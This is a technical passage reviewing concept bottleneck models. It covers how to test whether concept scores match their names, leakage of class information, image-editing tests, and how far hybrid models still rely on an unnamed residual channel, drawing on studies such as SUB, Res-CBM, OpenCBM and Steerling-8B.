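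But the model with relevant concepts scored about 85%, so random strings still gave about 60%, where chance is 1%. The score for a meaningless string varies from image to image, and thousands of such scores can identify a class fairly well. A non-linear step makes the model more sensitive to the concept list, but it doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after.

The non-linear step also reduces accuracy. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the loss through distillation, training the final layer to match both the outputs of a linear probe and the true labels.

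| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

They say the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. In their equations, distillation trains only the final layer, so it can't add information to the concept scores, but it can teach the final layer to make better use of any leaked information already there.

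#### Judging a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose an entropy measure that judges a concept list before anyone trains a classifier on it. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into shares p that add up to one, and computes

H = −Σ p·log p

H is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score equally. The table gives the average H per image for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP. The relevant concepts are phrases from GPT-3 for objects and scenes, and human-defined attributes for birds.

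| Concepts | SAIL, objects | SAIL, birds | SAIL, scenes | CLIP, objects | CLIP, birds | CLIP, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 4.48 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.54 | 4.56 |

With SAIL, relevant concepts clearly score better on the measure, at least for objects and scenes. With CLIP, Roman law scores slightly better than bird attributes as a description of birds. Tapli and colleagues report a clear separation across all the models they tried, but the CLIP figures don't support this, and most naming methods use CLIP. The measure also can't show whether an individual name is right. A score that responds strongly to grey backgrounds would look suitably selective under the name "found near water".

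### Comparing scores with human labels

A more direct test of a name is to have people label held-out photographs for the named property and compare their labels with the score. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random photograph with the property scores higher than a random one without it, counting ties as half. In the warbler example, comparing photographs within each species shows that the name is wrong. The area is 0.75 over all the photographs but 0.44 within each species, where 0.5 is chance.

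Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, made this kind of comparison for parts of objects, such as a bird's tail or a building's arches. They paired classes that normally have the part with classes that never do, then compared CLIP's average scores for the part in three groups of images.

| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
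|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB, birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet, everyday objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the group without the visible part scored higher than the group with it, so chance would give 50%. For birds, the score differs by almost three points between classes but by only 0.03 between images with and without the visible part. CLIP's score seems to reflect what usually goes with the class rather than what the image shows. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images without the part are more often close-ups, which tend to raise the score, so this may explain some of the failures.

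Their remedy gives more weight to the parts of CLIP's image network that respond at the concept's actual location. This raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds and from 0.495 to 0.596 for everyday objects, so detection remained weak. Classification accuracy on birds fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.9%.

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's scores with labels for expert-defined concepts.

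| Dataset | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, birds | 75.8% | 24.4% |
| RIVAL, objects with simple attributes | 95.6% | 58.9% |
| AwA2, animals | 90.1% | 49.0% |

On CUB, CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to the wrong parts of its body. For one bird, CLIP's highest-scoring concepts included an orange bill, throat, breast and forehead, several of which were wrong. Selvaraj and colleagues don't give a formula for concept accuracy. Most of CUB's 312 attributes are absent from any one photograph, so a rule that always answered "absent" would probably be right far more than 24% of the time. The 24% figure therefore can't be read as the share of yes-or-no answers that a sensible detector gets right.

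Adding a small trainable layer and nine labelled examples per species raised concept accuracy on CUB to 63.5%. On AwA2, a similar number of labels raised it to 81.1%, but the highest-scoring concepts for a chimpanzee included "smelly". The labels describe species, so a model can be scored correct on "smelly" just by recognising a chimpanzee.

#### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A truly missing concept may have no labels. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) matched a model's 369 free-form concepts to CUB's attributes by wording, to compare the concept scores with human labels. It found matches for 279. This method could not test the other 90, which is where one would expect to find concepts that CUB lacks. "Found near water" would be among them, because CUB's attributes describe the bird and not its surroundings.

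Someone therefore has to label new photographs for the proposed concept without seeing its score. The photographs must again include ovenbirds beside streams and waterthrushes on dry ground. Asking people whether a name fits a list of words, as in the Steerling-8B study, tests the name against the words but not against the score.

#### Extra information in the score

Even a score that agrees well with human labels may carry extra information about the class. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this as

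leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

where I is mutual information, ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true concept, y is the class, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing either. In the warbler example, H(y) is one bit. The true presence of water gives 0.40 bits about the species and the score gives 0.53, so the leakage is 0.13.

Moreau and colleagues studied models that classify news stories from text and images, and found more of this leakage in poorly detected concepts than in well-detected ones. Their "true" concept values came from CLIP and a text-similarity model rather than from people. Even zero leakage wouldn't confirm a name, because a score that responded to gravel rather than water could still give exactly 0.40 bits about the species.

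The extra information often comes from the wrong part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues trained bird classifiers that computed each concept score from only small patches of the photograph. The accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. For concepts about the bird's body, this suggests hiding everything except the relevant part and checking whether the score still agrees with the labels.

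### Editing the photograph

Human labels can't distinguish water from grey if the two always occur together, but image edits like MAIA's can. For example, the same warbler could be shown against four backgrounds: a grey stream, a green pool, grey gravel and brown leaves. A score for water should be high for the stream and the pool, while a score for grey should be high for the stream and the gravel.

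The simplest edit is to remove part of an image. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) does this to pictures of a chainsaw and an ostrich and records how their similarity to discovered concepts changes. This helps to locate what a concept responds to, but removing a stream, for example, removes both the water and its colour, so the test can't show which one mattered. Removal also leaves a gap unlike anything in the training images, and the gap itself may change the score.

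In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) replaced attributes instead. Their dataset contains 38,400 synthetic images of 33 CUB bird species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator asked for this bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two images together, one of a blue jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, kept them similar during the early generation steps, and discarded the second. For each combination of species and attribute, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which a question-answering model was most confident of the new attribute. People then checked a sample of these.

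Bottleneck models and several leading vision-language models could not reliably detect the changed attributes. Given the blue jay with a yellow crown, one bottleneck still predicted a blue crown, and its other concepts also matched an ordinary blue jay exactly. It had apparently classified the species and then output that species' usual attributes. A model that does this would still pass a comparison with species-wide labels on ordinary photographs.

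No comparable dataset appears to exist for discovered concepts, but the method could be adapted to habitats. The edits would need a control, because a new background can also change the lighting or blur the edge of the bird. Replacing one patch of brown leaves with another would show how much the score changes when the habitat stays the same.

#### Tracing the effect on the prediction

Even a score that responds only to water may have little to do with the model's decision. With a linear final layer, the change in the waterthrush output after an edit is

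Δŷ = a·Δc + (changes from the other concepts) + (change from the residual channel)

where c is the water score and a is its weight. Suppose that replacing the stream with dry leaves lowers the output by 2.0. If the weight is 0.5 and the water score falls by 0.6, the concept accounts for only 0.3 of that change, or 15%. The name describes the score correctly, but most of the effect of water reaches the prediction by another route.

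The other terms help to find that route. If the score for "streaked breast" falls although the bird is unchanged, that score contains information about the background. If the residual's contribution falls, the residual channel still contains information about water, and the new concept has replaced only part of what the channel contributed.

A large contribution from the water score would support the claim that the model uses water, although water could still be a shortcut.

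### Will better vision-language models solve this?

Newer models might make fewer errors than CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP's concept labels with those of Grounding DINO, which locates objects described in words, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The table gives precision and recall against reference labels, in percent.

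| Model | Artificial shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The bird results support the reply, since both alternatives did much better than CLIP. But LLaVA did worst on artificial shapes, even though the concepts were simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures were too unlike the models' training images. They expect larger models to help, though these would need substantially more computing power, and they also recommend designing bottlenecks that tolerate wrong labels.

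In their work on SUB, Bader and colleagues tested InternVL-2.5, the question-answering model they used as a filter, on real bird photographs. After they tuned its confidence threshold, it identified 45 of CUB's 312 attributes with at least 90% accuracy. Direct questions can therefore give reliable labels for some fine details, though most attributes did not meet that standard.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and multimodal models have improved considerably since, so the error rates may overstate the problem today. Better models would help most when they score the concept themselves. If a bottleneck keeps a learned direction and only looks up its name, a better name doesn't change what the direction responds to.

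Developers who choose a vision-language model by accuracy may also choose the wrong one. Tapli and colleagues found that SAIL was far better than CLIP at telling relevant concepts apart from irrelevant ones taken from Roman law. But with the same image network, SAIL had the lowest accuracy of the four models they compared, 85.6% on ImageNet100, while CLIP had 89.2%.

A small number of human labels may be an easier remedy. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tested this on the same artificial shapes. An ordinary bottleneck trained on 0.71% of the concept labels had a concept F1 score of 0.77, while three models that took their concept labels from vision-language models scored between 0.54 and 0.57. One of the three, Label-free CBM, still scored 0.96 on the task, slightly above the 0.94 of the bottleneck with human labels, so anyone comparing only task accuracy would have chosen the model with the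 worse concepts.

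## Does the residual shrink as concepts are added?

Suppose a search adds "found near water" to the bird model's concept list. If the residual channel mainly carried information about water, the model should now depend less on that channel. Four quantities could show this, and some may fall when others don't.

| What could shrink | Measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The channel itself | Number of residual dimensions | One dimension can carry the whole label |
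| The unexplained weights or outputs | Share of the squared weights, or of the variance of the outputs, that the concepts fail to reproduce | Includes differences that never change a prediction |
| The accuracy lost without the channel | Accuracy with the channel on minus accuracy with it off | Corrected and spoiled predictions cancel out |
| The channel's part in each prediction | How often switching it off changes the predicted class, or its share of the class score | An average can hide a class that depends on the channel completely |

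Suppose the concepts alone classify 80 of 100 warbler photographs correctly, and the full model classifies 90 correctly. The residual channel may have corrected 10 predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 20 and made 10 wrong. Switching it off lowers accuracy by 10 points in both cases, but it changes 10 predictions in the first case and 30 in the second.

Two of the earlier methods each track one of these quantities to decide when to stop searching. CT-CBM compares accuracy with and without the channel, and AnyBottle monitors the explained variance of the teacher's outputs.

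### How often the channel changes the prediction

Debot and Marra run each hybrid model in two modes. The default mode works as usual. The bottleneck mode replaces the residual r of each image with a value r₀ that is the same for every image, so the image can affect the prediction only through its concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both modes predict the same class:

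SIS = (1/n)·Σ 1[ŷ(c, r) = ŷ(c, r₀)]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. In the warbler example, the score is 90% in the first case and 70% in the second.

A score from a test set is only an estimate. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the estimate from n images is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). They give a margin of two points for 1,000 images at 95% confidence, but the formula gives 4.3 points, and a two-point margin would require about 4,600 images. If the score rises from 60% to 62% on 1,000 images after a concept is added, the increase may therefore be due to sampling error.

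The score can also miss changes that matter. If the two warblers make up 1% of the photographs, the score can reach 99% even though the model cannot distinguish them without the channel. Computing the score separately for each class avoids this. The score is also unaffected by changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class task.

#### A complete concept list is not enough

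Debot and Marra tested five kinds of hybrid model on two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive from the other labelled attributes, which do not fully determine the answer. On MNIST-Addition, they predicted the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits, so the concept list was complete.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel in both tasks. On MNIST-Addition, these included models whose final layer was a neural network, which could have computed the sum from the digits alone. A channel can therefore stay in use even when no concept is missing.

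Debot and Marra's method of switching the channel off may exaggerate this dependence. For models trained only for accuracy, they generally set r₀ to the average residual vector. A neural network may never have received a vector like that in training, so its predictions could change for that reason alone. Models trained with their penalty, described next, learned r₀ during training, so they were also trained in bottleneck mode.

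The penalty adds a term to the training loss:

β·D(p_on, p_off)

Here p_on and p_off are the predicted probabilities with the channel on and off, D measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the models with a neural-network final layer reached high accuracy on MNIST-Addition while barely using the channel. On CelebA, a larger β made the models less dependent on the channel but also less accurate.

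The loss in accuracy can be small. The most accurate linear model on CelebA scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. When predicting "young", the penalised model put most of its weight on concepts such as "gray hair", while many of the largest weights in the other model were on unnamed values. The penalty also made models' predictions change more when concepts were corrected.

Debot and Marra compared the penalty with two simpler methods on CelebA. Dropout, which sets the whole channel to zero for random batches during training, raised the score only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Imitating the two training passes of Res-CBM raised the score only slightly. A likely reason is that the first pass makes the concept path as accurate as possible, but nothing in the second pass limits how many predictions the residual changes.

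#### When the final layer needs the channel

Without the channel, the linear model lost most of its accuracy on MNIST-Addition. Its final layer makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible sum. To recognise the sum 9, for example, it must accept the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 4) but reject (4, 4) and (5, 5). No linear rule can do this, for the same reason that none can detect when exactly one of two concepts is present.

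The problem would disappear if the model picked the sum s with the highest score instead of deciding about each sum separately. The score 2s·(i + j) − s² is linear in the digit concepts and is highest when s = i + j, so a linear layer could solve the task without any residual.

Debot and Marra found a similar problem in a model that predicts with logic rules. The model could have represented the task but did not learn suitable rules. When they supplied rules from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect and hardly used the channel. If a model still uses its channel after several additions to the concept list, it may therefore help to change the final layer before searching for more concepts.

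### The argument from dimension

Once a list has as many linearly independent concept vectors as there are features, d, the bottleneck loses no information. The unexplained part of a classifier's weights can then shrink to nothing even if the concepts are meaningless. With V for the weights of a linear probe and W for the concept vectors, setting A = V·W⁻¹ gives

A·W·f = V·f

for every image. The bottleneck now makes the same predictions as the probe, whether the rows of W stand for bird attributes or random words. Shang and colleagues use this argument to recommend keeping the number of concepts below d.

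The remainder also shrinks steadily before the list reaches that length. With d features, k random directions leave an average share of 1 − k/d of the squared weights unexplained, so 500 random directions would explain about half when there are 1,024 features. A shrinking remainder is therefore evidence for the concepts only if it shrinks faster than it would with random directions.

#### OpenCBM's results

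Tan and colleagues measured the remainder for lists of different lengths in *Explain via Any Concept*. They drew phrases at random from LaBo's list for CUB, which has 50 phrases for each of 200 species, or 10,000 in all. They used these phrases to reproduce the weights of their trained classifier, which scores 83.3%. OpenCBM's features match the vectors of CLIP RN50, the version it uses, which have 1,024 dimensions. The last column below shows how the error would fall if the phrases were random directions. It starts from the measured error at 500 phrases because the paper does not give the total squared length of the weights.

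| Share of list | Phrases | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Error with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 44.1% | 287.67 | 287.67 |
| 6% | 600 | 61.1% | 232.67 | 232.8 |
| 8% | 800 | 64.0% | 138.1 | 123.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80.3% | 68.1 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 82.94% | 32.35 | 0 |

Going from 5% to 20% of the list cut the error by 89% and brought accuracy close to that of the full classifier. But from 500 to 600 phrases, the error fell almost exactly as much as expected from random directions, and after that it fell more slowly. The rate of decline is no evidence that the phrases suit the classifier better than arbitrary vectors would. The first 500 may have done better than chance, but checking this would require the total length of the weights.

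Accuracy rose less evenly than the error fell. Going from 600 to 800 phrases removed 95 units of error and added 3 points of accuracy, while going from 800 to 1,000 removed 70 units and added 16 points. Some parts of the weights evidently matter much more for classification than others. Chance in which phrases were drawn may also have contributed.

The error at 2,000 phrases is puzzling, because 2,000 vectors should be able to reproduce any weights in 1,024 dimensions. The phrase vectors may all lie in a smaller subspace, perhaps because nearly all of them describe birds, in which case no choice of phrase weights could remove the remaining error. Or the phrases may cover every direction, but some only weakly. Suppose that two phrase vectors differ by 0.01 in some direction and no other phrase covers it. Reproducing a component of 0.5 in that direction would take phrase weights of +50 and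 −50. A solver that stops early or penalises large weights would leave part of that component unexplained. The paper does not name its solver, but computing the rank of the phrase matrix would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Large opposing weights would also make a perfect fit hard to use. A reader who saw "bright yellow" with a weight of +50 and "beautiful yellow color" with −50 would learn little about the bird.

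Tan and colleagues also report that accuracy on one species, the yellow-breasted chat, rose from 50% to 94.4% when they went from three phrases per species to five. The whole list grew from 600 phrases to 1,000, close to the number of features, so the extra dimensions could explain much of this gain. The additions included "medium-sized sparrow", "blue iris" and "legs are covered in black hair". In their example photograph, the phrases written for the chat still contributed most to the prediction. Repeating the experiment with 400 random words in place of the added phrases would show how much of the gain depends on what the phrases mean.

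All of these phrases came straight from LaBo's list, so the results don't show how quickly OpenCBM's own search for missing concepts would reduce the error. A targeted search should reduce the error faster than random sampling, because it picks phrases by how well they fit the remainder. For the same reason, a fair comparison would require running the search on a bank of random vectors too.

### What remains when the residual dimensions reach zero

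In Res-CBM, the number of residual vectors reaches zero by design, even if important concepts are still missing. The gap between the model and a linear probe is more informative. The share of this gap that discovery closed is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (probe accuracy − accuracy before)

The table applies this formula to the accuracies that Shang and colleagues report for their base bank, the finished model and the probe. The gaps are in percentage points.

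| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD-A, animals | 15.4 | 4.5 | 70% |
| LAD-E, electronics | 9.5 | 6.2 | 35% |
| LAD-F, fruit | 30.4 | 7.7 | 75% |
| LAD-H, hairstyles | 35.0 | 10.6 | 70% |
| LAD-V, vehicles | 11.2 | 3.7 | 67% |
| CUB, birds | 12.3 | 9.7 | 21% |

The 30 new concepts closed at least two thirds of the gap on four tasks and about a fifth of it on birds. All six models finished with no residual dimensions, yet the remaining gap ranges from about 4 to 11 points.

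Random directions would probably have helped much less. The CUB base bank has 177 words, which leaves up to 847 of the 1,024 dimensions uncovered. Thirty random directions would explain only about 30/847, or 3.5%, of the remaining weights. Accuracy may not closely track the share of weights explained, but with a share this small, the extra dimensions alone are unlikely to account for gains of 70%.

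However, Res-CBM trains its new vectors on the labels, and trained vectors can do far more than random ones. K − 1 well-chosen directions are enough to separate K classes, just as three numbers per text are enough for the four classes of AG News. On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM learns 10 vectors, and nine could match the linear probe regardless of which words were assigned to them. The similarity loss pulls the vectors towards words, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. The shares in the table therefore measure how useful the new vectors are. They would also measure how useful the new *words* are if the final accuracy were computed with the words' own CLIP vectors.

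### Steerling-8B: a falling share with a fixed list

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each Steerling-8B prediction comes from the supervised concepts k̂ and the discovered concepts û rather than from the residual ε. For a token y with output weights W_y, the concepts' share is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over held-out predictions. This share rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining and reached 0.876 after the additional training stage. In that stage, Madsen and colleagues also dropped parts of ε three times as often as before, which probably contributed to the last increase.

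The share also rose with training compute across a series of smaller models. Madsen and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to these results and used the curves to predict the share for Steerling-8B.

| Curve for the diffusion models | Variation explained | Ceiling | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on compute alone | 50% | 1.00 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Based on model size and training tokens | 88% | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.876 |

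Under the first curve, the residual's share would eventually vanish, while under the second it would level off at about 14% however large the model became. The second curve fits the small models better, but Steerling-8B's residual share is already slightly below 14%, though within the margin of error. The trend is therefore good evidence that the share falls with scale, but weak evidence that it would reach zero.

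The supervised list was the same at every model size, so this trend doesn't come from adding concepts. In smaller experiments, with 1 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues raised the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of supervised ones and found no measurable gain on any metric. If the discovered concepts' vectors shared a 256-dimensional space, as they do in the final model, the extra ones could not add any new directions.

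The measure has another weakness besides counting discovered concepts together with supervised ones. It can understate the residual's importance when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose supervised concepts add 3 to a token's score, discovered concepts subtract 2, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 5/6, or 83%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

The concepts' share can change even when the predictions do not. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every token shifts all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if this adds 5 to the concepts' part of every score and nothing to the residual's, a token's contributions of 3 and 1 become 8 and 1, and the concepts' share rises from 75% to 89%. Measuring contributions to the difference between the scores of the two most likely tokens would avoid this.

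Removing the residual automatically makes the share 100%, without any new concept. Madsen and colleagues kept ε because they measured a loss of capability without it at the 1-billion-parameter scale, which suggests that ε carries useful information that neither group of concepts could replace.

Debot and Marra's score would be a useful check on the finished model. One could replace ε with its average and count how often the most likely token changes, then repeat the test with both ε and û replaced by their averages. The second test would show how far the model can predict from its supervised concepts alone.

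### Why an old residual can survive a new concept

In the wading-bird example, the label is y = c + m, where only c ("long legs") is on the list and the channel supplies m ("found near water"). Once a search adds m to the list, the model can divide the work in many ways:

y = (1 − t)·c + (1 − s)·m + (t·c + s·m)

The bracket is the residual channel's part. Every choice of t and s fits the label perfectly.

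Suppose training resumes from the old model with t = 0, s = 1 and a weight of zero on the new concept. The label error is already zero, so minimizing it requires no change to the model. The list now contains "found near water", but the model still gets that information entirely through the channel.

If the channel computes m on the same scale as the new concept, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) minimises (1 − s)² + s². This gives s = 0.5, so half of the evidence about water would still pass through the unnamed path.

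Refitting in sequence works better. Switching off the residual channel and retraining the final layer on the concepts gives both concepts a weight of 1 and leaves no remainder, so a new residual trained from scratch has nothing left to fit. In practice, some remainder would remain because concept detectors make mistakes, and improving the water detector would help more than adding another concept.

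A penalty on the channel can also move the work to the new concept, but it makes the size of the residual harder to interpret. Suppose that training adds β times the average squared contribution of the channel to the squared label error. Before the search, with c and m uncorrelated and of variance one, the model minimises

(1 − s)² + β·s²

which gives s = 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, the penalty halves the channel's contribution although the list still lacks "found near water", and the model becomes less accurate as a result. After the search adds an accurate score for m, any positive β gives s = 0. To see what the new concept contributed, one should therefore use the same β before and after adding it, and report accuracy as well.

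These predictions come from a simplified linear model. Debot and Marra tested their penalty on real models and found that it reduces reliance on the channel, but they used a fixed concept list for each task, so their results don't show how the penalty interacts with concept discovery. An experiment on CelebA could test the two together by leaving "gray hair" off the list, training a hybrid model to predict "young", and then restoring the concept. Comparing continued joint training, sequential refitting and the penalty would show which moves the evidence about hair color out of the channel. Restoring a random attribute instead would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.
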